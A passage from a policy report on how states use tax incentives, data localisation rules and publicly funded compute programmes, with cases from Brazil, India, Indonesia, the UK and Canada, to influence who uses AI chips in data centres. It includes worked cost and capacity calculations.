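Congress did not vote in time, and the measure lapsed on 25 February 2026. The lower house had approved a replacement bill the day before. The Senate passed it without substantive changes on 1 September (Senado Federal, *Incentivo para instalação de data centers no Brasil é aprovado pelo Senado*, 2026), and the president signed it on 15 September as Law 15,504 (Senado Federal, *Projeto de Lei n° 278, de 2026*, 2026). The tax benefits also depended on a companion bill, which both houses passed on 3 September, according to the law firm BMA.

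Redata suspends two social contributions, a federal tax on manufactured goods and import tax on equipment for approved data centres (Senado Federal's *Sancionada lei de incentivo para a instalação de data centers* (2026) gives the full list). The import tax relief covers only goods with no Brazilian equivalent, which should include advanced AI chips. The regime lasts five years, according to BNamericas' *From batteries to underground data centers*. Startupi's *Redata* (2026) estimates the cost at R$5.2 billion in 2026 and more than R$7 billion over the first years. The 2026 estimate now looks too high because the law was not enacted until mid-September.

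The replacement bill appears to keep the domestic share. BNamericas describes local provision of storage and processing capacity as a condition of the bill, and *Carta Aberta ReData* (2026), from the technology industry association Brasscom, still lists capacity for the domestic market among Redata's obligations. The 10 per cent figure comes from the lapsed measure but probably carries over, because the bill tried to make the same policy permanent, as Machado Meyer's *PL 278/26 seeks to reinstitute Redata* explains. However, Congress left the final rules to the executive, and the effect of the requirement depends largely on how those rules define capacity.

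Redata is a tax law rather than AI-specific legislation, but it illustrates that a government can rarely waive taxes on its own authority. Brazil's first attempt at the relief lasted about five months, and a developer that had planned a site around it would have had to wait until September to learn whether it would return.

### India and Thailand

India offers more generous terms than Brazil and asks for less compute in return. In its February 2026 budget, the government proposed a tax holiday until 2047 for foreign companies that sell cloud services worldwide from data centres in India. To qualify, a company must serve Indian customers through an Indian reseller. This keeps domestic sales within the Indian tax system and gives officials a local firm they can ask for customer records. It does not require anyone to keep chips available for Indian users, and the reseller has no information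 about customers elsewhere.

Thailand's Board of Investment has exempted approved data centres from corporate income tax for up to eight years. Its main conditions have covered matters such as energy efficiency and training for Thai staff, so they are similar to the building conditions in Singapore and Malaysia. The country has since become more demanding about electricity. Eco-Business' *Thailand tightens data centre rules as AI boom strains power grid* reports higher tariffs, guarantees for grid connections and closer scrutiny of water use, along with wider access to renewable power.

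A long tax holiday also weakens the state's bargaining position. If India decides in 2035 that it wants a tenth of the capacity for its own researchers, it can't offer the tax relief in exchange, because it will already have promised that relief for another twelve years.

### What 10 per cent of a 200-megawatt site yields

A reserved share is substantial on paper. Suppose a site draws 200 MW from the grid, the size MITI uses as its benchmark, has Singapore's PUE of 1.25, and contains only H100 servers. NVIDIA's own H100 server holds eight chips and draws up to about 10.2 kW, including the power for its processors, memory and fans.

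200 MW ÷ 1.25 = 160 MW for computers

160,000 kW ÷ 10.2 kW ≈ 15,686 servers

15,686 × 8 ≈ 125,500 chips

Ten per cent is roughly 12,500 chips, or somewhat fewer after allowing for the power used by storage and networking equipment. At their theoretical peak, these chips could reach the reporting threshold in President Biden's 2023 order, 10²⁶ operations, in about 94 days. Their combined TPP would be about 198 million, more than sixteen times the threshold in the American data-centre rule.

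Whether local users would benefit depends first on the price. Suppose the market rate is US$3 per chip-hour, meaning one chip for one hour. A university team that wants 256 chips for 30 days would pay:

256 × 24 × 30 × $3 = $552,960

Few university departments can afford that. If the rule reserves capacity but sets no price, the operator can offer the chips at the market rate, find few takers and report that it has complied. The chips then stand idle, or the operator rents them to its usual customers after a decent interval. A discount would change this, but somebody has to pay for it. If local users took up the whole reservation at half price, the operator would lose:

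12,500 × 8,760 hours × $1.50 ≈ $164 million a year

An operator facing that cost would build elsewhere unless it got at least as much in tax relief. The government could instead spend the same money on its own GPUs and allocate them as it liked.

The word "capacity" causes as many problems. If it means electricity, the operator can use the reserved 16 MW for storage and ordinary servers and provide no AI chips. If it means chips of any kind, the operator can set aside old ones. NVIDIA's A100, from 2020, has a TPP of 4,992, so 12,500 of them provide less than a third of the computing power of the same number of H100s. A cloud provider that already sells 30 per cent of its services to Brazilian banks and shops could also meet a 10 per cent condition without changing anything, so the condition matters mainly for sites built to serve customers abroad.

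"Domestic" needs a definition too. A foreign AI lab could set up a subsidiary in São Paulo and rent the reserved chips through it, and a local broker could buy discounted hours and resell them overseas. To prevent this, the rule would have to define "domestic" by who ultimately uses the chips.

A workable clause would count chip-hours on chips above a stated TPP, and require the operator to replace those chips when it upgrades the rest of the site. It would tie the price to what the largest customer pays, since small buyers rarely get the same discounts. It would also let the operator sell unclaimed hours to anyone after a fixed notice period. The percentage should probably fall as the industry grows. If Malaysia's whole 23,500 MW went to H100s on the same assumptions, a tenth would be almost 1.5 million chips, far more than local researchers and start-ups could use.

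### Bargaining before and after construction

The state has the most leverage before it signs, when the firm is competing for power and land and every month of delay costs it money. Once the building is open, officials could threaten to cut the electricity, but that would also cut off service to hospitals or banks that use the site, so the threat is hard to believe for a minor breach. Investors may also bring claims if the state imposes new terms on existing sites.

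Malaysia still has time to add a reporting duty, since by MITI's count 43 of its 60 approved projects have not started construction. Many of these will presumably need further permits, power connections or tax decisions. Requiring them to report their chips and customers at that point would be much easier than adding the requirement to the four projects already running.

Tax relief on equipment is more useful for oversight than land or grid connections, because operators replace AI chips every few years and need the relief again each time. A state that grants it separately for each generation of chips can check how the operator used the previous generation. Suspending taxes also gives officials a penalty they can use without shutting anything down. Under Brazil's special regimes, a suspension normally becomes permanent only after the company has met its commitments, and the company owes the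 tax if it fails to meet them.

Competition between host countries limits how far governments can use these tools. Nicholas Tuan, a director at the property consultancy Savills, told Reuters that closer scrutiny in Malaysia may send investment elsewhere and that his firm was already seeing more enquiries about Thailand. But he also said that Johor remained among the most stable locations for infrastructure and government support. Thailand is also raising its own requirements for power and water.

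Singapore has attracted more than 20 proposals in each round despite its strict terms, because companies value its network connections and stable government and cannot easily find both nearby. It could probably require the next bidders to reserve compute for local users and still fill its quota. Brazil has less leverage because part of Redata's benefit is relief from Brazil's own high taxes on imported equipment. A developer could avoid such taxes by building in a country that doesn't charge them, without giving up a tenth of its capacity.

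## Data rules

Data rules let a state regulate whoever holds the country's data, including foreign firms that own no building or chip there. A bank can't serve Indian customers without handling Indian data, whereas a developer can avoid Brazil's taxes by building a data centre elsewhere. Governments mostly wrote data rules to protect privacy or to give regulators access to records. The rules affect compute indirectly, by limiting where a firm may process data and how it may use it.

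### Four kinds of data rule

| Kind of rule | Where firms buy compute | What they may run on it |
|---|---|---|
| Data localisation: store or process certain data inside the country | At home if the rule covers processing; possibly only storage at home if it doesn't | Any lawful work, as long as the data stays |
| Transfer limits: send data abroad only to some places or on some terms | At home or in a permitted country | Any lawful work that the transfer terms allow |
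| Security standards: protect data in a set way | From providers that meet the standard | Work the provider can isolate and protect as required |
| Purpose limits: use data only for permitted ends | Anywhere | Only uses that fit the person's consent or another legal ground |

More than 100 countries have localisation rules, according to A&O Shearman's *Geopolitics, AI, and data center development*, a law firm's overview. Its definition includes bans on sending data to particular countries, which affect compute differently. The US Justice Department, for example, restricts bulk transfers of sensitive personal data to China and Russia, but an American hospital group under that rule can still rent chips in Canada or Japan. Australia plans to tighten its conditions for disclosing personal data abroad, but Boulougouris and colleagues found no timetable for the legislation as of the end of May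 2026.

Security standards can determine whose hardware a data centre contains. The European Union's NIS 2 Directive, a cyber security law, already requires data centre operators to register with national agencies. In January 2026 the European Commission proposed barring these operators from using components from designated high-risk suppliers in their key assets, with fines of up to 7 per cent of worldwide turnover. The EU has an AI law, but this power would come from its cyber security law, which other states could copy.

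Purpose limits restrict what personal data may be used for, so a firm can't escape them just by moving the work to other chips. A hospital that collected scans to treat patients may need fresh consent before it trains a commercial model on them. Purpose limits can also apply to remote customers whom trade law does not cover. Malaysia's Personal Data Protection Act 2010 applies to a company established abroad if it uses equipment in Malaysia to process personal data, other than for transit, and requires it to nominate a local representative.

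On that wording, a Chinese retailer that analyses its shoppers' purchases on rented chips in Johor has duties under Malaysian law, even though it has imported nothing and signed no lease. However, the privacy regulator would first have to discover the retailer. The Act also covers only personal data in commercial transactions and gives the regulator no reason to ask how many GPUs the retailer uses.

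### India's payment-data rule

A regulator can impose strict data rules on global companies, as India's central bank did in April 2018 when it told every payment system operator to store all its payment data "only in India" within six months. The Reserve Bank of India's *Storage of Payment System Data* (2018) gives the reason as "unfettered supervisory access" to the records. The rule covers full transaction details, though for cross-border payments, operators may also store data on the foreign part abroad. Operators had to report compliance by 15 October 2018 and file a board-approved audit from an auditor on a government list by the end of that year.

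The legal basis for the storage rule is the Payment and Settlement Systems Act 2007, and the rule applies to firms authorised to run a payment system in India. An AI developer needs no such authorisation, but if it sells fraud detection to a card network, the network must make sure that the developer also follows the rule.

Three card networks were still not complying in 2021, more than two years after the deadline. From 1 May, the Reserve Bank of India barred American Express and Diners Club from taking new domestic customers (*RBI takes supervisory action on Card Networks*, 2021). In July it imposed the same ban on Mastercard for debit, credit and prepaid cards (Reserve Bank of India, 2021).

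| Network | Ban began | Ban ended | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diners Club | 1 May 2021 | 9 November 2021 | 6 months |
| Mastercard | 22 July 2021 | 16 June 2022 | 11 months |
| American Express | 1 May 2021 | 24 August 2022 | 16 months |

The Reserve Bank of India lifted each ban because the network had complied with the storage rule, which did not change. *RBI lifts the business restrictions imposed on Diners Club International Ltd* (Reserve Bank of India, 2021) cites "satisfactory compliance". The bank used the same words when it cleared Mastercard in June (Reserve Bank of India, 2022) and American Express in August (Reserve Bank of India, 2022).

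These bans suited their purpose because, unlike cutting off a data centre's electricity, they did not affect existing customers, and the networks lost only new business. The regulator could therefore keep the bans in place for more than a year. But the episode is poor evidence about AI chips, since a database of card payments needs only disks and ordinary processors.

### India's general data law

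The Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 lets firms send personal data to any country that the central government has not restricted, but it leaves stricter rules, such as the one on payment data, in place.

India's data protection law also lets the government designate firms as "significant data fiduciaries", based partly on how much personal data they handle and how sensitive it is. Under rules from November 2025, the government can specify personal data that these firms must not transfer out of India, after taking advice from a committee. If it listed medical scans, a designated hospital chain would have to analyse identifiable scans on machines in India. Designated firms must also check that their algorithmic software is unlikely to endanger people's rights, which comes close to a rule about AI.

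The provisions that set up a data protection board took effect in November 2025, but under the timetable the government published then, the main duties and the powers over transfers and designation do not begin until May 2027. Until then, rules from 2011 let firms send sensitive personal data to recipients abroad that protect it equally well.

Even when fully in force, the Act will hardly affect foreign customers of Indian data centres. An Indian company that processes data about people outside India, under a contract with a foreign client, is exempt from most of the duties, though it must still keep the data secure. The privacy authorities would therefore have little to enforce if a foreign lab trained a model in Mumbai on foreigners' data. India's proposed tax holiday to 2047 is meant to attract these same foreign customers.

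### Indonesia's Regulation 71

Indonesia has moved away from general data localisation. A 2012 regulation required operators of electronic systems for public services to have a data centre in the country, and many private firms feared that it applied to them. Government Regulation 71 of 2019 replaced it and set separate rules for public bodies and the organisations they appoint. These must manage, process or store their systems and data in Indonesia unless the storage technology is unavailable there.

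Private operators may keep and process data abroad, provided that Indonesian ministries and law enforcement can still supervise them and obtain access. Financial firms must also follow their own regulators' rules. The state has given up control over where most private computing happens in exchange for a right to inspect it. That right could be more useful for governing AI than requiring computing to stay in Indonesia, if officials can enforce it against a company with no Indonesian office.

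Indonesia's one crude means of enforcement is to block online services. A 2020 ministerial regulation requires private operators to register, including foreign ones that serve Indonesians, and in July 2022 the government blocked PayPal, Yahoo and the games platform Steam because they had not registered. It soon unblocked PayPal temporarily so that users could withdraw their money. India's bans on card companies avoided that problem because they did not affect existing customers.

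Regulation 71 was still in force at the end of 2025. By then Indonesia also had a Personal Data Protection Law, passed in 2022 and fully applicable since October 2024. The law allows transfers abroad if the receiving country has equal or better protection, binding safeguards are in place, or the person consents. The government had not yet finished the detailed rules.

### The argument from local data to control of compute

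Some governments hope that localisation will bring AI compute under their authority. The reasoning runs as follows:

1. Certain data must stay in the country.
2. AI work needs that data.
3. The work, and the chips that perform it, must therefore be in the country too.
4. The state controls what is in the country, so it controls the compute.

Some evidence suggests that data rules influence where firms build. A&O Shearman reports that customers increasingly want local storage, and that in Europe this is leading to smaller national data centres instead of large ones that serve the whole continent. An expert interviewed for *Compute North vs. Compute South*, a 2024 study by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, said that some European organisations needed to train very large models on data they could not take out of Europe. The expert inferred that cloud providers were responding, and "would be surprised"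 if they were not, but did not cite a particular cluster.

### How much AI work needs covered data?

The general models that use the most training compute learn largely from web pages, books and computer code, which developers can copy anywhere. A localisation rule for bank or health records would therefore not change where developers train these models. India's Act also excludes personal data that people have made public themselves.

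Covered data matters more in fine-tuning, when a firm takes a finished model and trains it further on a smaller set of its own examples. This usually takes far less compute. A common estimate of training operations is six times the number of parameters, which are the model's adjustable internal numbers, times the number of tokens in the data. For a bank that fine-tunes a model of 8 billion parameters on a billion tokens of customer records:

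6 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10⁹ = 4.8 × 10¹⁹ operations

One server with eight H100s, working on 16-bit numbers at its theoretical peak, performs about 7.9 × 10¹⁵ operations per second:

(4.8 × 10¹⁹) ÷ (7.9 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 6,100 seconds

This work would take about 100 minutes, or a few hours in practice, so requiring it to be done in the country would secure the use of one server for an afternoon.

The argument is stronger for inference. If a bank checks every payment with a model, or every hospital uses one to read scans, they need computing power continuously, and Sastry and colleagues judged that inference already used most AI compute. But providers have commercial reasons to run some inference near users anyway. The experts in the 2024 study pointed to slow responses over long distances and the cost of moving data. A government could therefore easily credit its localisation rule with chips that would have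 been installed without it.

### Storing at home and computing abroad

A rule that requires data to be stored in a country does not always require it to be processed there. The Reserve Bank of India's *Storage of Payment System Data* (2019), which answers operators' questions, states that there is "no bar" on processing payments outside India. The operator must return the data to India and delete the copy abroad within one business day or 24 hours of processing the payment, whichever is earlier. A card network can therefore use a model in a Singapore data centre to check each transaction for fraud, as long as it returns the data and deletes the Singapore copy on time.

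It is less clear whether the bank could train a model abroad. The fine-tuning job would fit easily within 24 hours, and the bank could keep the finished model abroad after deleting the records there. The Reserve Bank's list of payment data covers names, account details, passwords and transaction records, and a model's parameters fit that list poorly unless the model can reproduce the records. But the permission is for processing payment *transactions*, and training a model on old ones is hard to describe that way. The regulator would probably win this argument, since its stated rule is storage only in India and the exception is narrow, so a cautious bank would train the model in India.

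A government that wants data processed as well as stored in the country has to require this explicitly, as Indonesia does for many public systems and India may do for designated firms. Some trade agreements limit such requirements. If the law covers only personal data, a firm may still be able to remove the details that identify people and send the rest abroad.

### Where the machines are and who owns them

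Lehdonvirta, Wu and Hawkins have run two surveys that test the last step of the argument, that having machines within its borders gives a state control over them. For the first, they listed every cloud region of six large American and Chinese providers in October 2023. A cloud region is a group of connected data centres in one area, and customers choose which region does their work. The researchers recorded whether customers could rent any of five NVIDIA chips in each region and interviewed ten experts about the results.

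The researchers found 187 regions in 39 countries, of which 101 regions in 30 countries offered at least one of the chips. China had 27 and the United States 22. Only 17 countries, which the researchers call the "Compute North", had the A100 or H100, the chips they consider most relevant to developing AI. Another 13, the "Compute South", had only the V100 from 2017, which is better suited to running models than developing them. A V100 has a total processing performance (TPP) of 2,000, about an eighth of an H100's, based on NVIDIA's peak figure of 125 trillion 16-bit operations per second. All other countries are in the "Compute Desert", with none of these chips in the providers' regions.

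| Country, October 2023 | Cloud regions | With any of the chips | With A100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| Indonesia | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Singapore | 6 | 5 | 2 |

India had enforced its payment-data rule for years by then, yet two-thirds of its cloud regions had no AI chips. Singapore, which generally lets personal data leave if it receives comparable protection, had fewer cloud regions than India but more with AI chips. This fits the view that data-storage rules attract storage facilities rather than AI chips, but three countries are too few to establish that, particularly as Singapore serves customers across Southeast Asia.

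The OECD's *The geography of AI compute* acknowledges a more basic limitation, which is that the survey records which types of chip a region offers but not how many. Providers treat the quantities as highly confidential, and none of the ten experts would or could supply them. The first survey also left out Google's own AI chips. The OECD has since automated the method and sorted chips by what they can do. Its *AI compute* classes the V100 as able to fine-tune and run models, but not to train them from scratch. By that classification, Indonesia's V100s could do much of the work that uses covered data, though slowly.

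The second survey, from 2025, covers ownership. *人工智能计算主权*, a Chinese posting of Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu's study of AI compute sovereignty, distinguishes where data centres are, which country's firms own them, and which country's firms supply the chips. The study covered nine providers with about 70 per cent of the world market: the original six and three from Europe. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, they had 225 regions, of which 132, in 33 countries, had AI chips. Twenty-four of those countries had chips suitable for training. The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded* gives the ownership figures.

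| What the 2025 survey measured | United States | China | EU or Europe | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI regions by location | 26 | 22 | 27 (EU) | 57 |
| AI regions by owner | 87 | 39 | 6 (European firms) | 0 |

American firms own 87 of the regions. Only 26 regions are in the United States, so at least 61 of the American-owned ones are abroad. The supply of chips is even more concentrated. *Just 32 countries have an AI data center* (Keegan, 2025) reports an estimate that American companies' chips power 95.5 per cent of the world's AI accelerators. The survey did not count chips, so this is more likely a share of regions, and 126 of 132 regions is 95.5 per cent. Only the United States and China host AI chips from domestic suppliers.

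The zero in the last column should be read with care because the researchers chose only American, Chinese and European providers, so no Indian or Malaysian owner could appear. They also note that smaller local firms may matter in their home markets. The two surveys do not show a trend. China's count fell from 27 to 22, and Argentina, Chile and Peru disappeared, probably because of a change in which chips counted.

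A separate dataset is not limited to large providers. For *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) searched public sources for 193 countries and found 775 existing or planned data centre projects outside the United States, worth US$360 billion. They recorded who operates each project and weighted the projects by investment, a rough measure of computing capacity.

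| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% |
| Domestic, outside China | 10% | 11% |
| Other foreign | 12% | negligible |
| None identified | 53% | 36% |

Among projects whose operator Richardson and colleagues could identify, American firms accounted for about three-quarters of the investment. Investment with no identified operator is a large share of the total and could change that figure considerably, as could undisclosed Chinese projects. India is one of a few countries with more than US$10 billion in projects that have no known American or Chinese operator, so it may depend on foreign firms less than most countries do.

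### Two governments, one data centre

An American company that owns a data centre in India has to obey both Indian and American law, and Indian officials can enter the building. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American law enforcement demand data that American companies hold, wherever they store it. The US government's influence over who rents chips comes from its export controls, not from this Act.

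Foreign orders can also cut off a local user's service. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended the email and Teams accounts of Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on the refiner. India had no sanctions against it. Nayara went to the Delhi High Court, and Microsoft restored the accounts within days. The Indian courts evidently gave Nayara some leverage, but only after the service had stopped.

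Cloud firms now sell "sovereign" services to address these fears. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* finds that products from NVIDIA, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI can increase domestic control over infrastructure and data, but often rearrange a country's dependencies. For example, a local company may run the data center while software updates and replacement chips still come from the United States.

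Even if the data centre is locally owned, a localisation rule binds the bank that holds the data and gives officials no power over the data centre's other customers. If the bank rents 80 of the 2,000 chips in a hall, the rule determines where the bank's work on those 80 is done. The state still needs a permit condition, a licence or some other means to influence who gets the other 1,920. Some states even agree to give up part of their authority over local machines. Luxembourg and Saudi Arabia, for example, have offered to host "data embassies", cloud facilities that remain under another country's law.

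### What localisation costs local firms

Most estimates of the cost of localisation predate the boom in AI chips. In 2015 the security firm Leviathan compared cloud prices across countries and calculated that, in many of those considering localisation, local companies would pay 30 to 60 per cent more for computing if they could not buy abroad. An increase of that size would add between US$166,000 and $332,000 to the $553,000 bill in the earlier example, where a university team rents 256 chips for a month at $3 an hour each. Leviathan priced ordinary servers, so the gap for AI chips could be wider or narrower.

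In 2014, the European Centre for International Political Economy, a Brussels think tank that favours free trade, estimated that the data restrictions then proposed or in force would reduce GDP by 0.1 per cent in India and 0.5 per cent in Indonesia. If data localisation applied across the whole economy, the losses would rise to 0.8 and 0.7 per cent. The estimates come from an economy-wide trade model and depend on its assumptions about how much the rules raise firms' costs. The Indonesian estimates also don't reflect present law, because Indonesia relaxed its main rule in 2019.

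An essay posted by The Republic of Agora (2025) argues that government controls on cloud computing raise costs, slow growth and reduce innovation. Such effects are plausible for small firms, which can't spread the cost of a second data centre over customers in many countries. Their size should depend on how much data a rule covers. A rule that covers only card payments will cost a shop or a software start-up very little.

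Where a country has few AI chips, the shortage is a bigger problem than the price. The Decoder describes start-ups in Kenya, including Qhala and Amini, that lack local computing power and work at night, when overseas capacity is cheaper. If Kenya required them to keep all their data in the country, they would first need someone to build a data centre there with the right chips.

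## Public procurement and state-funded compute

A government can gain some say over who uses a chip by paying for access, even where data rules give it none. When it buys computing for its own departments, it can set terms for its suppliers. It can also buy or subsidise compute for researchers and companies and choose who gets it, or it can own the machines. These options require a budget and usually a tender, but no AI law.

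### What a contract can require

A legislature has to authorise each duty that binds people without their consent, but a contract binds only the firm that signs it. Within the limits of procurement law and trade treaties, the state can ask for any terms the supplier will accept at the price. A ministry with no general power to inspect data centres can therefore put an inspection clause in its own hosting contract.

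Suppose a health ministry rents 200 GPUs from a provider that has 2,000. The contract can require the provider to keep the work in the country, check the identity of everyone who uses the ministry's chips and open its logs to auditors. It can also give the ministry priority access to another 500 GPUs during an epidemic. The US government can require suppliers to fill its orders first under the Defense Production Act, but a state without such a law can buy similar priority. The provider will charge for this, and its contracts with other customers will need to let it interrupt their service.

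If the provider breaks its promises, the ministry can withhold payment, claim damages or end the contract. It can't prosecute, and ending the contract may hurt the ministry more than the provider if the ministry needs a year to move its systems.

The terms of state-funded compute can require more than the law does. In January 2025 India's electronics ministry, MeitY, invited proposals for foundation models, the large general models that developers adapt for many uses, and offered support that included compute credits. According to MeitY's *Union Minister of Electronics & IT, Railways and I&B announces major initiatives* (2025), applicants had to show how they would comply with the Digital Personal Data Protection Act and reduce bias. The Act's main duties are not yet in force, and no Indian statute places a general duty on AI developers to reduce bias.

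### Four families of public compute

*Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025), a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, sorts public programmes into four types according to how the state provides the compute.

| Family | What the state does | Examples | Main risk, according to Davies and Vipra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, general-purpose | Builds large scientific computers that can also run AI | US Department of Energy supercomputers, the EU's EuroHPC | Spreading money too thinly |
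| Direct, AI-focused | Builds GPU systems for AI | The UK's AI Research Resource | Entrenching monopolies |
| Decentralised | Supports networks of smaller facilities | China's municipal data centres | Nobody has tried it at very large scale |
| Market-based | Helps users pay commercial providers | The IndiaAI Mission | Subsidising incumbents |

The families group programmes by how they deliver compute, which doesn't reliably show who controls it. In India's market-based programme, private firms hold nearly all the chips, but a government body approves the users.

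*Mapping global approaches to public compute* (Davies and Vipra, 2024) recorded US$600 million of planned GPU subsidies in India and a cancelled British supercomputer that would have cost about £900 million. India has since signed up more than 38,000 GPUs, and in June 2025 the British government revived the Edinburgh supercomputer with up to £750 million in funding. Canada, which was not in the briefing's country table, announced a C$2 billion compute strategy a month after the briefing was published.

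### How India admits providers

The IndiaAI Mission has a budget of ₹103.7 billion, or about US$1.15 billion at ₹90 to the dollar. In August 2024 it invited cloud firms to join a panel of approved suppliers for 36 months (IndiaAI, *Inviting Applications for Empanelment of Agencies for providing AI Services on Cloud*, 2024). Under the tender document, which Inc42 quotes, IndiaAI approves the end users, so the state can ration access to chips it does not own.

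Nineteen firms bid, and ten passed the technical review. They then competed on price separately for each type of chip. The lowest bidder joined the panel first, and the others could join if they matched its price. The firms include Jio Platforms and Tata Communications, which are subsidiaries of some of India's largest business groups.

Bidders offered 18,693 GPUs in the first round, including 12,896 H100s, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). Two months later, a minister told the Rajya Sabha (2025), the upper house of India's parliament, that only 14,517 were on offer at the lowest prices, probably because some bidders had declined to match those prices. Further rounds brought the total to 38,231 by March 2026 (IANS, 2026).

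Separate contests for each type of chip have led to some odd prices. In March 2026, IndiaAI's *Ready Reckoner for Compute Users* listed the fastest version of the H100 at ₹153 per chip-hour in an eight-chip server. A slower version cost ₹251, while the newer H200 cost about ₹141.

The ministry also overstated some of its discounts. It advertised 88 per cent off the market price for a server with eight H100s, using a market price of ₹1,401 per chip-hour. The same table listed a market price of ₹480 per hour for a single H100, which would make the discount 65 per cent.

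### Who may apply, and what they pay

IndiaAI has different eligibility tests for different applicants. An established researcher needs an h-index of at least 5 (five papers with five or more citations each), 150 citations in total, or a publication in a sufficiently prominent journal. A start-up needs government recognition, experience in AI, and either annual revenue of ₹5 million or funding of ₹10 million. A government body needs a letter from a senior official.

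Applicants then submit a technical plan, the impact they expect and an estimated bill. The portal automatically approves requests for less than 5,000 GPU-hours, enough to run one eight-chip server for about 26 days, and a committee reviews larger ones. IndiaAI accepts requests from the 1st to the 25th of each month and publishes the committee's decisions on the 10th of the next, so a large request takes two to six weeks if the committee keeps to its schedule. Successful applicants must start within 30 days or lose the approval. The rules also provide for regular audits and allow access only from approved internet addresses, which helps officials monitor users.

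Take the university team from the earlier example, which wanted 256 H100s for 30 days:

256 × 24 × 30 = 184,320 GPU-hours

184,320 × ₹153 = ₹28,200,960

State's share at 40 per cent: ₹11,280,384

Team's share: ₹16,920,576

The team pays about US$188,000, roughly a third of the US$553,000 it would owe at US$3 per chip-hour. Its request is about 37 times the limit for automatic approval, so it must go to the committee. The team pays ₹91.80 per chip-hour, close to the ₹92 for an H100 that the minister quoted in Lokmat Times' *IndiaAI Mission* (2025). The ₹65 that the government quotes more often is an average that includes much weaker chips.

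Developers of foundation models get better terms. The state covers all their compute costs, according to Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups*, and they keep the intellectual property. But Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam* describes a plan for the government to acquire shares in Sarvam, one of the developers, through convertible instruments tied to its subsidised compute. In 2024 Davies and Vipra found that governments seldom asked for equity in exchange for compute. Even a small stake could give the state rights to information that outlast the grant, depending on the terms.

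### Idle chips and waiting companies

*Democratising Compute in India*, a February 2026 commentary from the Takshashila Institution, a Bengaluru think tank, counted just over 300 users and 15,114 GPUs in use, out of about 40,000. It suggested that slow approvals might explain the low use. Another possible reason is that some of the GPUs had not been installed. In June 2025, providers had installed only about half of the 34,333 GPUs approved by then, according to Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt’s IndiaAI Mission*.

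The latest official figures, in ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026), are from August. The government had approved 237 projects for subsidised compute and sanctioned 9.318 million GPU-hours. Spread across the whole pool, that is very little:

9,318,000 ÷ 38,231 ≈ 244 hours, or ten days per chip

This total of 9.318 million hours probably leaves out the foundation models. IndiaAI's *Number of Our Users* puts the subsidy allocated so far at ₹13.26 billion. Even at ₹397 an hour, the highest price per chip in the March list, those hours would cost only about ₹3.7 billion. Most of the subsidy must therefore have gone elsewhere, presumably to the few developers whose costs the state covers in full.

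In October a senior official told Business Standard there was "not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now". Two weeks later, Business Standard's *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip* (2026) described companies waiting three to six months for GPUs. One of them, the payments firm Juspay, said it was short of chips and would gladly spend more on them.

Both accounts can be true, because the pool doesn't offer what these companies want. Juspay wants GPUs under its own control so that it can run open models at a fixed cost. The public pool grants time for approved projects, but a customer-service chatbot has to keep running after a project ends. Abhijeet Kate, a cloud consultant interviewed for *India's AI compute race* (Singh, 2026), said that more than 60 per cent of the start-ups requesting access wanted GPUs for inference. He added that leases lasted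 no more than seven days, which made even fine-tuning risky. Omprakash Subbarao, who runs a research company at the Indian Institute of Science, told Singh that many of the pool's chips suit inference better than training the largest models. If both men are right, India has many of the chips its start-ups need but rents them out on terms designed for research.

Opinions also differ on who should get priority. Of the 190 projects approved by March 2026, 78 belonged to government entities, more than to any other group. Subbarao would give a basic allowance to researchers working on safety and Indian languages, and more to start-ups that show results. Hari Balaji of the consultancy EY would concentrate the chips on a few strong developers, because the best models depend heavily on scale. Balaji's approach suits a state that wants a national champion, but it would make the committee's choice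 of winners a large part of India's AI policy. The published eligibility tests do not cover the risks of the models those winners build.

The government is now changing the deal for suppliers to encourage them to sell spare capacity to customers worldwide at commercial rates. The officials who described this to Business Standard discussed the price of these sales but did not mention any check on the buyers. The suppliers had asked for this permission, so the government had a good opportunity to require the names of large foreign customers in return.

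For the next 10,000 GPUs, the state will buy five years of GPU time itself and hand it out as applications arrive. If it buys every hour, the commitment is very large:

10,000 × 5 × 8,760 = 438 million GPU-hours

That is 47 times the August total. It would cost about ₹25 billion at the official's example price of ₹57 for an Intel Gaudi 2, and about ₹74 billion, or 71 per cent of the Mission's original budget, at his example price of ₹168 for an AMD MI300X. The state would gain firm control over allocation but would pay for unused chips, including in the fifth year, when they would be well out of date.

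### Britain and Canada

The British programme relies mainly on ownership, while Canada's combines subsidies with plans for a public system. This is how they stood at the end of 2025:

| | UK: AI Research Resource | Canada: Sovereign AI Compute Strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 5,448 NVIDIA GH200 chips in Bristol and more than 1,000 Intel GPUs in Cambridge | C$2 billion, including up to C$300 million to help smaller firms rent compute |
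| Who may apply | Mainly UK researchers, with some calls open to companies | Small and medium-sized Canadian firms for the rental fund |
| Allocation | Research funders judge proposals, and the AI Security Institute has priority access | Officials select projects and pay part of the bill |
| What users pay | Nothing | About a third of the cost of Canadian compute, or half if the compute is foreign |
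| Main condition | Use for the approved project | Spending on eligible compute, with support of C$100,000 to C$5 million |

Ownership gives the British government the most direct control over access. The government could give its own AI safety researchers priority without asking a cloud provider to move other customers. Isambard-AI, the machine in Bristol, is also large enough for serious work. It could perform 10²⁶ operations in about seven months if all its chips ran at their theoretical peak on 16-bit numbers, leaving no capacity for anyone else. The government planned to expand the resource twentyfold by 2030. It also planned to appoint programme directors with wide freedom to assign compute to national priorities, an approach closer to Balaji's than to Subbarao's.

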